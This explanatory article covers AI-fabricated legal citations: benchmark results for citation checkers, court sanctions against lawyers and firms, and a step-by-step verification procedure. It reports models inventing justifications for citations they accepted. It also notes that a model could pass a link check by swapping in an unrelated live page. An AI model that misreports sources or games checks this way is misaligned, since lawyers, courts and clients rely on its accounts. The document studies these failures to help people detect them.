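Pincites rely on the page breaks in commercial publishers' printed volumes, and free copies of a decision often lack them. To find out whether a case is still good law, lawyers use a citator, an index of how later courts have treated each decision. Shepard's on Lexis and KeyCite on Westlaw dominate American practice, and CourtListener has no equivalent. Legal Tech Monitor's *Filevine Takes On Shepard's and KeyCite* (2026) calls a strong citator the "Holy Grail" of a legal research platform and lists four other companies that have tried to build one in recent years.

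### The Princeton benchmark

Liu and colleagues' test, LePhantomCite, has 1,300 short excerpts. They took 1,000 from 245 briefs filed in federal appeals courts between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers could have used ChatGPT, and planted errors in half of those excerpts. The other 300 are statements by older language models about what a case decided. The researchers checked these by hand in Westlaw and found 42 correct.

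They then ran five models as agents, so each model chose its own next step. The agent first lists every citation, quotation and stated holding in the excerpt and marks each one as correct, hallucinated or pending. It then chooses one of eight actions, such as looking up a reference in CourtListener, searching the web, fetching an opinion or searching within one it has already fetched. After each action it updates the list and chooses again, up to 30 times. GPT-5 took 15.3 steps on average for excerpts that typically contained two citations.

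The researchers also tested Claude Code, Anthropic's commercial agent, on 390 of the excerpts, using the model Opus 4.8 with access to CourtListener and the web. The number of errors of each kind in the table is calculated from the published percentages.

| Kind of error | Errors in the test | Found by GPT-5 | Found by Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | 31 | 100% | 93.5% |
| Case name mismatch | 57 | 100% | 83.8% |
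| Incorrect pincite | 53 | 52.8% | 3.6% |
| Verbatim misquote | 42 | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| Content misrepresentation | 131 | 83.2% | 66.4% |
| All errors (recall) | 314 | 84.4% | 62.8% |
| Share of alarms that were right (precision) | | 40.8% | 76.1% |

GPT-5 found more errors than Claude Code, but six in ten of its alarms were false. If each correct alarm matched one error, GPT-5 raised roughly 380 false alarms, about one per excerpt, compared with about 60 for Claude Code. The better choice depends on who handles the alarms. A court clerk who screens hundreds of filings might prefer Claude Code, while a lawyer with one brief and a careful assistant might accept the extra checking that GPT-5 requires.

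The perfect scores in the first row are weaker evidence than they seem, because the researchers created the non-existent citations using abbreviations for law reports that don't exist, such as "446 Cal. Rptr. 4th 183". A program with a list of real law reports could reject these without looking up any case. It would not catch the invented Varghese citation, which used the Federal Reporter, a real law report. GPT-5's perfect score on mismatched names is better evidence, because the name and the reference were both real and only the combination was false.

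About half of GPT-5's 49 misses were wrong pincites. Of the opinions the agents retrieved, 19.9 per cent had no usable text or no page numbers, and a better model wouldn't change that. Other misses had more to do with how the agent worked. In 36.7 per cent of all its misses, GPT-5 ran out of steps before it had finished with the citation. It had often wasted steps by repeating failed lookups, which happened in 39.7 per cent of excerpts. Sometimes it found a passage, searched for it again in slightly different words, got no result and then treated the original match as uncertain. An operator's software could prevent some of this by storing each result and blocking identical requests.

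Access to sources still made a large difference. Without any tools, GPT-5 found 58.2 per cent of the errors, presumably from memory and oddities in the text. Real briefs will be harder to check than these excerpts. The longest brief the researchers collected has 193 pages and more than 1,000 citations.

### Genuine cases that the database lacks

With tools, Gemini 2.5 Flash found more errors, but its warnings became less reliable as its precision fell from 25.3 to 16.9 per cent. Some of its false alarms came from gaps in CourtListener, whose lookup could not find 132 of the genuine citations in the test. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9 per cent of these as hallucinated, GPT-5 flagged 25.0 per cent, and Claude Code flagged 14, or about one in ten.

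Most such citations have only a Westlaw or Lexis number. American courts issue many decisions that no printed reporter includes, and lawyers cite them by their number in a commercial database, such as 2006 WL 644442. Of the 27,949 different citations in the briefs that Liu and colleagues collected, CourtListener lacked 2,854, about one in ten. Sometimes CourtListener has the decision but not the commercial number. In those cases, Claude Code often found the decision by searching for the content of the opinion, but this does not check the number.

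GPT-5 tried to look up *Walters v. Benedict College* by its number, 2006 WL 644442. The lookup failed, so GPT-5 searched the web, found a document from a different federal court that cited the case under the same number, and marked the citation as correct. Of the 132 missing citations, GPT-5 confirmed 40 through other sources and left 33 undecided.

A citation checker should be able to report "undecided" when the evidence is insufficient. The program in LawNext's trial could not, and it showed the same "not found" message for real cases with only a Westlaw number as for cases the journalist had invented. A user therefore couldn't tell a gap in the database from a fabrication.

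An operator with a Westlaw or Lexis subscription can close much of this gap. People without a lawyer usually can't, since commercial providers may charge up to $100 per query, according to Liu and colleagues. The problem is smaller in Canada because CanLII, a free public database, covers all Canadian courts and is generally complete for decisions after 2001. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* recommends that American courts consider making all case reporters and official versions of opinions free to access.

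### Fake cases inside the databases

A database can also return a result for a case that never existed. When Castel sanctioned the lawyers in Mata, he attached the text of the invented Varghese decision to his order. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) recounts that Westlaw and Lexis both added that text along with the order and turned its citations into links to other fake cases. Within a few days, the publishers replaced the text with a picture of it so that nobody could search it or follow its links.

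Both publishers now put a warning above any opinion that discusses suspected fabrications. On 5 June 2026, 889 opinions on Lexis and 797 on Westlaw had one. They leave the false citations in the text because these are part of the court's record, but try not to link them. Sometimes a fake case name still links to the real case printed at the cited location. Lexis is introducing a system meant to prevent this.

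These opinions can mislead an automatic checker that looks for mentions. A text search for Varghese v. China Southern Airlines would find two genuine federal decisions that name it, Mata and Fletcher. GPT-5 confirmed the Walters case by finding a court document that cited it, and the same method would produce apparent support for Varghese. A capable model would probably read the surrounding sentences and see that both courts call the case fake, but a simpler program that counts mentions would not. LePhantomCite can't show how often this happens, because its invented references are unlikely to appear in any court's opinion.

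The warnings also depend on somebody noticing the fabrication. UNC Law Library reports that at least one judge has cited fake authority. If nobody noticed that an opinion relied on an invented case, the opinion would enter the databases with no warning, and later readers would find a court apparently treating the case as real. A checker should therefore accept only the record of the decision itself as proof that a case exists and treat mentions elsewhere as a reason to keep looking.

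### Whether the source supports the claim

Once the right text is available, a person or a program has to compare it with the sentence that cites it. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, tested how well models do this without having to search for the text. He took about 2,000 citations from court opinions and 750 from briefs and corrupted them in up to three ways: replacing the case with a random one, replacing it with another case cited in the same document, or keeping the case and changing only the page. Each model received the paragraph containing the citation and the text of the cited page, or of the whole decision if the citation gave no specific page. It then had to answer whether the citation was on point and give a reason.

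Fourteen model set-ups caught 93 to 100 per cent of the random cases and 74 to 93 per cent of the cases taken from the same document, a version that Verma could build only for court opinions. When the page was wrong, they caught 37 to 61 per cent of cases for opinions and 52 to 83 per cent for briefs. In one example, from a suit over Donald Trump's casino bonds, a sentence quoted a rule that courts must read statements in context. Verma changed the cited page from 364 to 371, which describes competition among casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and claimed that page 371 "explicitly says" a sentence about context that does not appear there.

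About two-thirds of GPT-5's misses came with an invented justification of this kind. The model seems to have identified the subject of the case and treated that as proof that the page supported the sentence. Invented justifications are a serious fault in a checker, because a lawyer may read the explanation instead of the page.

Verma then wrote a stricter prompt telling the models to look for the quoted words and judge the page itself, not the general topic. The table gives results for a few of the models on court opinions.

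| Model | Wrong pages caught | Genuine citations flagged | Wrong pages caught, stricter prompt | Genuine citations flagged, stricter prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.5% | 4.1% | 51.5% | 5.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.3% | 11.0% | 67.7% | 13.7% |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 59.8% | 13.1% | 73.2% | 19.5% |
| GPT-4o | 60.6% | 34.9% | 77.5% | 49.3% |

The prompt made every model more likely to flag good citations as well as bad ones. Claude Opus 4.6 had the smallest increase in good citations flagged by mistake, but it still missed almost half of the wrong pages.

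A text search would have caught many of these misses. Most of the wrong-page examples contain a quotation, and in 92 per cent of those that GPT-5 missed, the quoted words were nowhere on the page. An operator should run the search first and use the model only for paraphrases. The true catch rate may also be somewhat higher than the rate in the table, because some of the pages Verma labelled wrong probably did support the sentence. Legal analysts who reviewed a small sample agreed with his labels 84 to 88 per cent of the time.

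Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, report much better results on a similar task. They gave seven models the full text of 85 recent decisions of New York's highest court and 3,396 short claims about them. A language model wrote the claims to imitate the notes that lawyers put in brackets after a citation to explain what the case held. Some claims were true to the decision, some contradicted it and some added details that it doesn't contain. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, classified 97 per cent of the claims correctly. It may have had an advantage, because it had also extracted the real examples on which the researchers modelled the claims.

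Across the seven models, 15.4 per cent of the claims that the decision didn't mention were accepted as supported, compared with 4.3 per cent of the claims that it contradicted. Llama 3.3 70B accepted 49 per cent of the unmentioned claims. The models did worst when a claim brought in a precedent that the court had not cited, which is close to what a fabricating model does. Models can find a conflict between two sentences more easily than they can establish that a long opinion doesn't mention something.

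Demir and Canbaz attribute some errors to the models' general legal knowledge. For example, one decision upheld a conviction under section 600 of New York's traffic law without describing the offence. At least six models had trouble with claims such as that the case involved leaving the scene of an accident, which is what section 600 covers. Many lawyers would accept that description, so this part of the test may be too strict. But the same reliance on general knowledge would let a model approve a correct rule attributed to a case that never stated it.

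The studies' different methods can explain most of the gap between their results. Verma used real legal sentences, which are more like those in a real brief, and asked about a single page. Demir and Canbaz used claims that a model had written to be true or false, and let the checker find support anywhere in the opinion.

Demir and Canbaz suggest combining several models, because there were only eight claims that all seven got wrong. A majority vote might not help much, however, because at least four of the seven were wrong on 158 claims, or 4.7 per cent, while the best model alone was wrong on about 3 per cent. Sending a claim to a person whenever any model flags it would miss fewer errors but raise more false alarms.

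### An audit attached to the answer

A tool can also check its answer while preparing it. In *GANDR*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a system with two roles. A Drafter uses retrieved passages to write a legal answer that always gives the conclusion, then the rule, then its application, with a source for each claim. A Critic, which is the same model in a separate conversation, then checks the draft. It sees the question, the passages and the draft, but not the Drafter's reasoning, so that the reasoning can't influence its assessment. It splits the explanation into single claims and marks each as supported, partly supported, unsupported or miscited.

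In one published example, a user asks whether a contract covers intellectual property ownership. The Drafter answers that it doesn't and cites clause 9. The Critic marks this as unsupported because clause 9 is about sharing revenue. The mark is fair, but it also shows a limit of checking claim by claim. No single clause can prove that a contract leaves something out, so a person would have to read the whole document.

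Qian and colleagues compared the Critic's labels with those of two people with legal training on 148 claims. When the Critic flagged a claim as less than fully supported, it was right 80 per cent of the time, and it found 88 per cent of the claims that were not fully supported. It was much less reliable at choosing among the four labels.

GANDR reached the right conclusion with only valid citations on 70.8 per cent of 185 legal questions, compared with 59.5 per cent for the best of five other systems. A citation counted as valid if it pointed to a passage that the search had returned, whether or not the passage supported the claim. The researchers don't attribute this gain to the audit. In 98.6 per cent of runs, the system released the first draft once it had passed a simple format check, regardless of the Critic's notes. When they made the system rewrite any draft in which the Critic accepted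 fewer than 95 per cent of the claims, the score fell to 48.1 per cent, because the answers got worse with each revision. The Critic's notes are therefore more useful as a list for a human reader than as instructions to the model.

### Invented web addresses

Consulting reports and research summaries cite web pages more often than court decisions, and software can check whether a web page exists by trying to open it. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, did this for pages cited by ten products with web search. If a page didn't open, they looked for a copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of the web. They treated the page as having gone offline if the archive had a copy, and as invented if it didn't.

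By this definition, the products invented between 3 and 13 per cent of their web addresses. Rao and colleagues call their estimates conservative, but some of the rates could also be too high, because the archive is incomplete and a real page that it never saved would count as invented.

Two of the products were deep research agents, which run many searches and write long reports. Together they invented 10.7 per cent of their addresses, compared with 4.8 per cent for the eight simpler products. Most of that difference comes from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro agent, which invented 13.3 per cent of its addresses and supplied nearly three-quarters of all the addresses the two agents gave. OpenAI's agent invented 3.5 per cent. Rao and colleagues suspect that an agent may blend the addresses of several pages it has read, and that OpenAI's may cite only pages it has visited, but they couldn't inspect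 how either product works to confirm this.

Their remedy is urlhealth, a free 83-line program that sorts addresses into live, dead, probably invented and unknown. They gave three models the program as a tool so each could test its links and replace the bad ones before finishing. The table shows the share of addresses that didn't work, on the same 435 questions.

| Model | Without the tool | With the tool |
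|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% |

This is a far larger improvement than any prompt has produced for case citations. The remaining failures are probably somewhat more common than the table shows. The program classified 10 to 20 per cent of addresses as unknown, often because the site blocked automated visitors or had a paywall. When the researchers opened a sample of unknown addresses in a real browser, 11 per cent were dead. If that share holds for all three models, another 1 to 2 per cent of their links don't work.

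The model also has to act on the results. In an early trial, the small model gpt-5-nano called the tool but kept proposing addresses that the tool had already flagged, in some cases for 14 rounds, and 7.5 per cent of its final links didn't work. Rao and colleagues measured only whether a page exists, so a model could pass their test by replacing an invented address with that of a live page unrelated to the claim.

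### How much an alarm is worth

A checker's precision depends on the share of citations that are false. In LePhantomCite, about a quarter of the citations contain an error, far more than in most real briefs. As an illustration, suppose that a checker with GPT-5's recall of 84.4 per cent goes through 1,000 citations and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the genuine ones. The two fabrication rates used here are those of GPT-5.1 and of the best GPT-4o model in the Princeton drafting experiment.

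| | 6.57% fabricated | 1.23% fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated citations | 66 | 12 |
| Caught | 55 | 10 |
| Missed | 10 | 2 |
| Genuine citations flagged | 47 | 49 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 54% | 17% |

(The counts don't always add up because of rounding.) The checker is identical in both columns, yet in the second one about five alarms in six are false. Better drafting models will push more organisations towards that column. With b for the share of citations that are fabricated, r for recall and f for the share of genuine citations flagged, the share of alarms that are right is

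rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

When b is small, f matters most. Reducing f from 5 to 1 per cent would leave about ten false alarms in the second column, and half of all alarms would be correct, whereas perfect recall would catch only two more fabrications.

At a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, a lawyer with 40 citations in a brief would look up about two genuine ones unnecessarily, which is manageable. False citations that the checker misses are harder to deal with, because nothing marks them. In the first column, about one in 90 of the citations that the checker passed would still be false. An operator can miss fewer phantom cases by using a plain lookup, which finds nearly all of them, and using a model only for questions that need judgement.

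### Tools in use

CourtListener's lookup is the easiest tool to assess, because its coverage is public and the Princeton team tested it independently. Free Law Project introduced the current version in 2024. Before that, organisations had to use an unofficial service that handled one citation at a time (Free Law Project, *Citation Lookup API*, 2024). The lookup answers the first two of the six questions, and an operator has to add checks for the other four. For example, it doesn't extract pincites, so Liu and colleagues wrote their own code for that.

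Anyone can use PelAIkan, Charlotin's citation checker, which he used on the Kansas case in his database. The free version handles three documents a month, according to TinyApps' *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). Nobody appears to have published an independent test of how many errors the program finds or how many genuine citations it wrongly flags.

Commercial products are advertised as going further. Above the Law's *New Tool Catches AI Hallucinations in Legal Briefs* (2026) describes RealityCheck, from the legal software company BriefCatch, which is meant to check whether a quotation appears in the opinion and whether it supports the point. It labels each citation green, yellow or red. The evidence is BriefCatch's own case study of the brief in Fletcher. A court had already listed that brief's errors, so the company knew the answers in advance. Such a test can show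 that the program finds errors, but it is a poor test of false alarms.

Other claims are even harder to evaluate. Counsel Stack's *Citation Verification API* advertises 29 million citations, more than 40 categories of error and an average response time of about 45 seconds, but the number of categories doesn't measure how often the program identifies any of them correctly. Filevine claims that its citator, described in Legal Tech Monitor, checks the particular passage a lawyer wants to rely on instead of applying one signal to the whole opinion. That would be a real advance on Westlaw's red flags, but so far the only support for the claim is the company's own description.

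A checker that does well on artificial test material may do less well on real documents. Rao and colleagues give the example of CiteAudit, a checker for scientific references, which was 97 per cent accurate on generated examples and 90 per cent accurate on real ones.

A buyer can test a citation checker before signing a contract. Liu and colleagues propose their published test, LePhantomCite, for this purpose, although a vendor could tune its product to a public test. A better trial would add some of the organisation's own old briefs, with a few planted errors that the vendor hasn't seen. It should also include genuine cases cited only by Westlaw number and others cited with abbreviated names, because the checker in LawNext's trial wrongly rejected both kinds.

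## The final human check

A lawyer who signs a court paper is responsible for every citation in it, even if a checking program has passed them all. The American Bar Association applied this duty to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512 (2024). *Jordan v. Chicago Housing Authority* (2025), an order on false citations from the Circuit Court of Cook County, Illinois, quotes the opinion's passage on court papers. Before filing, lawyers must review the tool's output, including its analysis and citations, and correct any misstatement of law or fact. They must also add any missing controlling authority, meaning a decision that the court has to follow. A citation checker can't find this omission, because the missing case isn't in the draft.

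In *Fletcher v. Experian*, decided on 18 February 2026, a lawyer could not describe how she had checked her brief. Heather Hersh had signed the reply brief with the 16 fabricated quotations and five further misstatements. When the Fifth Circuit asked how she had verified it, she said she had relied on "publicly available versions of the cases". The judges searched the case summaries on the free websites she named and found none of the disputed wording. When the court asked directly about AI, Hersh admitted using it, but only to organise her arguments and shorten paragraphs. She described no steps to verify her factual statements, and Elrod concluded that she had taken none. The court fined her $2,500 and noted that the penalty would probably have been lower if she had been more forthcoming.

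### Whether courts need a rule about AI

The Fifth Circuit had earlier drafted a rule requiring everyone who filed a document to certify either that no generative AI was used to prepare it or that a human had checked the AI-generated text for accuracy. The court received 13 comments, and many commenters called the rule unnecessary because lawyers already had a duty to submit accurate papers. The judges dropped the rule and posted a reminder of that duty on the court's website.

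Florida took a different approach in the rule change that UNC Law Library links to the burden on court staff. Under *In re Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515* (Supreme Court of Florida, 2026), anyone who signs a filing, including a person without a lawyer, represents that its legal authorities "exist and are accurately cited". The rule took effect on 15 June 2026, and penalties range from a reprimand to dismissal of the case. A separate order bars Florida's local courts from adding their own AI disclosure or certification requirements, because several had done so and the requirements varied from court to court.

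Florida's rule doesn't mention AI, so it is closer to the Fifth Circuit's position than it first appears. The rule's older promise, that a document has good grounds, extends only to the signer's "knowledge, information, and belief", but the new promise has no such limit. An honest belief that Varghese was real would therefore not make the new promise true. The new promise may still leave a gap, since a lawyer could argue that a correct reference to a case that held the opposite is "accurately cited". The promise of good grounds would then have to cover the misrepresentation.

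Other judges have used reminders or individual orders. *Candor, Accuracy, and Responsibility in Court Filings* (2026), from the chambers of Magistrate Judge Jason A. Robertson in Oklahoma, restates that under Rule 11, filing a paper certifies a reasonable inquiry. In a case listed in the law firm Ropes & Gray's tracker of court orders on AI, a plaintiff admitted knowing little about legal research. The judge imposed no penalty but ordered him to attach a sworn declaration to any future filing prepared with generative AI. The declaration must name the tool, highlight the parts the tool wrote and confirm that they are accurate.

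A special rule can help people who have never heard of Rule 11, because they see the question when they sign. A busy clerk could also use disclosures to decide which papers to check first. But accurate disclosure depends on the signer knowing how colleagues wrote the draft. The partner who signed the Illinois motion believed that his firm prohibited AI, so he could have certified in good faith that nobody had used it. His certificate would have been false, and the judge might have checked less because of it. Florida's wording avoids this problem because it covers the citations, which anyone can look up.

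Neither kind of rule stops someone willing to sign without checking. A routine certificate would hardly have stopped Tricia Lindsay, who gave a false account of her "typical" checks in a sworn statement answering a direct court order, according to The Volokh Conspiracy.

### Whether penalties deter

Penalties have not visibly reduced the number of cases. On the day of her order, Elrod found 239 American cases in Charlotin's database of lawyers submitting AI hallucinations. By early June the total was roughly 420, judging from UNC Law Library's figures. AI use was growing over the same months and judges were looking harder for fabrications, so the count could have risen even if penalties made many lawyers more careful.

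Some people continued to submit fabricated citations after a penalty. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) quotes an order against Rajan, a lawyer for nearly 40 years, who asked for a "modest deterrent penalty of $950" because he had already paid more than $73,000 in sanctions. Some of those sanctions may not have concerned AI. In the New York dispute with the leftover editing line, the court had imposed a financial penalty and restricted further motions. The plaintiff's later papers opposing sanctions still contained hallucinated citations, according to the National Law Review.

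Penalties failed to deter these people, and lawyers who started checking citations after reading about Mata do not appear in the records. Florida's change allows a fairer test. Researchers could run citation-checking software on random samples of Florida filings from before and after 15 June 2026, and compare the results with those for filings from a state that kept its old rule.

Judges also vary in how they punish similar faults, which makes penalties harder to predict. Bobb (2026), in *When AI Hallucinates, Federal Courts Are Drawing Differing Lines on Lawyer Sanctions*, contrasts *Farris*, where the lawyer lost his fee and his place in the case, with *Dec v. Mullin*, decided four days earlier. In *Dec*, the Seventh Circuit only admonished the lawyer, whose few false citations were in a routine section and did not affect the result. Neither court required proof of bad faith.

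### How a large firm missed an invented case

In January 2025, a Chicago jury awarded $24 million to the families of two children with brain damage from lead paint in a public housing apartment. The Chicago Housing Authority's lawyers, from the 440-lawyer firm Goldberg Segalla, asked the judge to overturn the verdict. The trial judge had excluded evidence of other sources of contamination, and their motion cited *Mack v. Anderson* as a Supreme Court decision that allowed such evidence. The case does not exist, and even the citation looked wrong because it pointed to a volume of decisions by the state's lower appeals court.

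Danielle Malaty, a partner, had found the case with ChatGPT and hadn't checked it. She expected three other partners to review her work, including Larry Mason, the lead partner, whose signature was on the motion. Mason checked it for typos and to make sure it described the trial accurately, and told the judge that nobody expected him to check more than 58 cases. He relied on a colleague who co-led the appeals group. An assistant filed the finished papers using a template with Mason's electronic signature.

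We can safely conclude that none of the partners tried to open *Mack*, because anyone who tried would have found that they couldn't. If two reviewers each miss 20 per cent of false citations, and their mistakes are independent, only 4 per cent get past both. But extra reviewers don't help when each one assumes that someone else has opened the sources.

From July 2023, Goldberg Segalla's written policy prohibited AI use without approval. On 12 March 2025, five days before the motion, the firm replaced this ban with a requirement that lawyers "meticulously review" AI output. Malaty had begun using ChatGPT on the case in January, while the ban was in force. Mason said he suspected nothing because of the ban, so it had failed to stop Malaty from using ChatGPT and had made Mason less careful.

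The firm then responded badly when the error was discovered. The families' lawyer reported in May that he couldn't find *Mack*. Goldberg Segalla investigated, dismissed Malaty and apologised for one improper citation. On 17 July, Mason told the judge three times that only one case was at issue. The families' lawyer checked the rest and found 14 places where the motion cited cases for things they did not hold. He found more errors in two earlier filings, including a second non-existent case. The firm attributed only the two invented cases to AI, so a review limited to passages known to come from a chatbot could have missed the other errors.

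Judge Thomas Cushing considered the conduct after the discovery more serious than the original failure. Mason had had 58 days to read the cases in his own motion. In December 2025, Cushing ordered the firm to pay $49,500 and Mason $10,000. The total equals 59.5 hours of work on the matter by the families' lawyer, at $1,000 an hour. Cushing also struck two sections of the motion, including the whole argument that the damages were excessive.

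### Policies, delegation and late drafts

The Delaware firm Richards, Layton & Finger avoided a penalty in Leiske v. Kidd in November 2026, partly because of its AI policy (Legal 500, *Law Firm Escapes Sanctions By Having Clear Policy For Use Of AI*, 2026). The firm had barred unapproved AI tools in 2023, and from July 2025 it required an experienced lawyer to review AI output. More than 200 employees had completed its ethics training. The partner who filed the faulty brief chaired the firm's AI subcommittee. He had drafted parts of the brief with a tool he was testing that the firm hadn't approved for general use, and he left the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal.

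The court fined him $2,500 but did not fine the firm. It accepted that senior lawyers routinely and properly have junior staff check citations, but held that whoever signs remains responsible for making sure somebody has reviewed the authorities. Goldberg Segalla, the Illinois firm, also had a policy, but the two outcomes aren't directly comparable because that firm had accepted responsibility and understated its errors, and different rules applied. In Delaware, the policy protected the firm from a fine but did not keep false quotations out of the brief, even though the partner had led training on AI and must have had ample warning.

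He also corrected the brief badly. The other side had reported the errors five days after he filed the original, according to a letter in the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Leiske v. Kidd* (2026). His new version removed the quotation marks around the invented words but still misstated what the cases had decided.

Responsibility can be even less clear when two firms share a case. American courts often require a lawyer from another state to work with local counsel, a lawyer licensed where the court sits. In Withers v. City of Aberdeen, a Mississippi case, both sides submitted filings drafted by out-of-state lawyers that cited non-existent cases. One local lawyer, Ridgeway, didn't use AI herself, and her firm had an AI policy. She discussed the substance of the drafts with her colleague but didn't check the citations. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Nonexistent Case Citations on Both Sides* (2026)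 quotes the judge's view that she was negligent but not dishonest, and still deserved a sanction.

Lawyers who receive a draft late can't count on leniency. In a Delaware federal case from November 2026, the local lawyer explained that he had received the brief at the last minute, but took responsibility for its errors. Keckley (2026) reports that the judge found all three lawyers on the brief had broken professional rules, but issued $3,000 sanctions against only the other two. David Cooper, the local lawyer in the Kansas patent suit, who also received his drafts on the day they were due, paid $1,000.

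### Why people skip the check

Lawyers who face a penalty have an incentive to give explanations that win sympathy, and courts see only the reviews that failed. These cases can therefore suggest why people skip checks, but they can't show how much each reason matters.

Time pressure is the most common explanation, and often a believable one. In a Pennsylvania suit involving IBSpot.com, the lead firm hired a local lawyer on 21 October 2025, and the court ruled on their first motion nine days later. The Eastern District of Pennsylvania (2026) found several false citations in the lawyers' memoranda. Time pressure explains the Chicago failure much less well, because Goldberg Segalla had obtained an extension for the motion and its lawyers still hadn't read all the cases two months after the warning.

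Mason's account suggests a different reason. He had lost repeatedly on the evidence about other sources of lead, so he avoided that part of the brief and concentrated on the trial facts. The invented case was in the part he avoided, and it was exactly what his side needed. Fluent text also makes an invented case easier to miss, because a tired reader has no reason to stop at a sentence that states a plausible rule and cites a familiar series of law reports. Bobb similarly notes that invented quotations attributed to real cases can pass a casual review.

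People also trust familiar brands, so a lawyer who would have doubted ChatGPT may accept the same sentence from a legal publisher. Mealey's *Lawyer Hit With $4,000 Sanction For AI's Fake Cites* (2026) reports on a Philadelphia order of 26 January, apparently in the IBSpot.com suit, about a motion with eight fake citations. They came from what the order called one of the "most premier and frequently utilized legal research tools".

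Better models could make human checkers more likely to miss fabricated citations, because there would be fewer to find. At the 1.23 per cent fabrication rate of the best GPT-4o model in the Princeton experiment, a checker would open about 80 genuine citations for every fabricated one. Someone who spends hours confirming correct references may start to feel that the work is pointless and miss the next error.

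In science, 85.3 per cent of the hallucinated references in the bioRxiv preprints remained after editing and peer review, which is the nearest thing to a measurement of human review. But most reviewers don't have to open every source, so a dedicated checker should do better. An organisation can measure how many false citations its own staff catch by planting some in copies of old documents. If staff catch 16 of 20, they have missed a fifth. The planted errors also give checkers something to find.

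### A procedure for one document

The procedure below is designed for a brief, but it also works for a consulting report or a scientific paper if the checker uses the publisher's copy of each source.

1. The drafter hands over a fixed version and lists the tools used to write it. Everyone on the case receives it at least one working day before the deadline, including local counsel.
2. A named checker who didn't write the draft lists every citation, quotation and statement about the case file. Software can start the list, but a person has to add facts that have no citation.
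3. The checker opens five sources at random. If one doesn't exist, the draft goes back immediately.
4. The checker then opens every remaining source by entering its reference in a case-law database. An AI summary doesn't count as the source.
5. The signer reviews the log, opens a few entries to test it, and reads in full the decisions on which the argument depends.
6. If anyone later changes a citation or the sentence it supports, the checker repeats that entry.

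The third step is a quick way to reject a bad draft. If ten of 40 citations are false, five random checks have a 78 per cent chance of finding at least one. If only one is false, the chance is 12.5 per cent, so the full check is still necessary when the sample is clean.

| What the checker compares | What goes in the log | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Case name, court, year and reference, against the database record | Database and record number | Correct a typing error; reject the draft if the case doesn't exist |
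| Quotation, word for word, against the decision | Page number and copied passage | Correct a small slip; reject the draft if the words are invented |
| The sentence in the draft, against what the court decided | The outcome in the checker's own words | Rewrite the sentence from the decision, or delete it |
| The case's current status, in a citator | Result and date | Replace the case, or explain why it still applies |
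| A statement about the case file, against the document | Document and page | Correct it, and check the argument built on it |

Each entry should also record the draft's version, the checker's name and the time. The copied passage is more useful than a ticked box, because checkers can't copy a passage from a case they can't open. If Hersh and Lindsay had done the checks, the copied passages would also have given them evidence to show the court.

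Rejecting a draft sends the drafter back to the sources, and the checker starts again. It also means checking everything else the same person or tool contributed to the case, including papers already filed, which Goldberg Segalla failed to do. If time runs out, the signer should remove the unchecked citations and any point that depends on them, or ask the court for an extension. Cushing also advised that the person who did the work, or actively supervised it, should sign.

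When somebody finds an error after filing, *Chancery Addresses AI Hallucinations in Court Filings* (2026) recommends telling the court promptly and submitting a fully corrected version as soon as possible. The lawyer should take full responsibility, explain how the mistake happened and describe what will prevent another.

### What the check costs

If checking a citation takes five minutes on average, checking 40 takes three hours and 20 minutes. The total is the same if 30 routine citations take three minutes each and ten important ones take 11 minutes each. Checking a long decision cited on a disputed point could take much longer.

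Whether AI still saves time depends on how long the document would have taken without it. Let M be the minutes needed to research and write it by hand, A the minutes to produce an AI draft, n the number of citations, c the minutes to check each one, and R the time spent replacing bad ones. Then

time saved = M − A − nc − R

M includes reading the cases, because a lawyer who drafts by hand must also read them. Suppose a brief takes eight hours by hand and one hour with AI. Using AI then saves 420 minutes before any checking.

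| Minutes per citation | Time to check 40 citations | Time still saved, before replacements |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80 minutes | 340 minutes |
| 5 | 200 minutes | 220 minutes |
| 10 | 400 minutes | 20 minutes |
| 15 | 600 minutes | None; 180 minutes lost |

If checking takes ten and a half minutes per citation, the tool saves no time. If replacing each false citation takes another half an hour, GPT-5.1's fabrication rate in the Princeton experiment would add about 79 minutes, reducing the saving from 220 minutes to 141. The best GPT-4o model's rate would add only about 15 minutes. For a document that takes four hours by hand, with the same 40 citations and an hour for the AI draft, the 200-minute check would take more time than the tool had saved.

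The easiest way to reduce checking time is to cite fewer sources. At the same rate, a brief with 15 citations takes 75 minutes to check. Every extra citation has to be checked, including *Mack v. Anderson*, which Mason dismissed as "just an extra" case. An operator can tell the tool to include only the authorities the argument needs.

Small fines alone may not persuade a lawyer who considers only money to do the check. At an illustrative $300 an hour, 200 minutes of checking costs $1,000. With the best GPT-4o model, the brief has a 39 per cent chance of containing at least one fabrication, so even if courts caught every such brief and imposed a $2,500 fine each time, the expected fine would be $975. The other consequences can be far larger. Checking the Chicago motion's 58 cases at the same pace would have taken just under five hours. Skipping the check cost the firm and its partner $59,500,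 and their client lost its argument that a $24 million award was too high.
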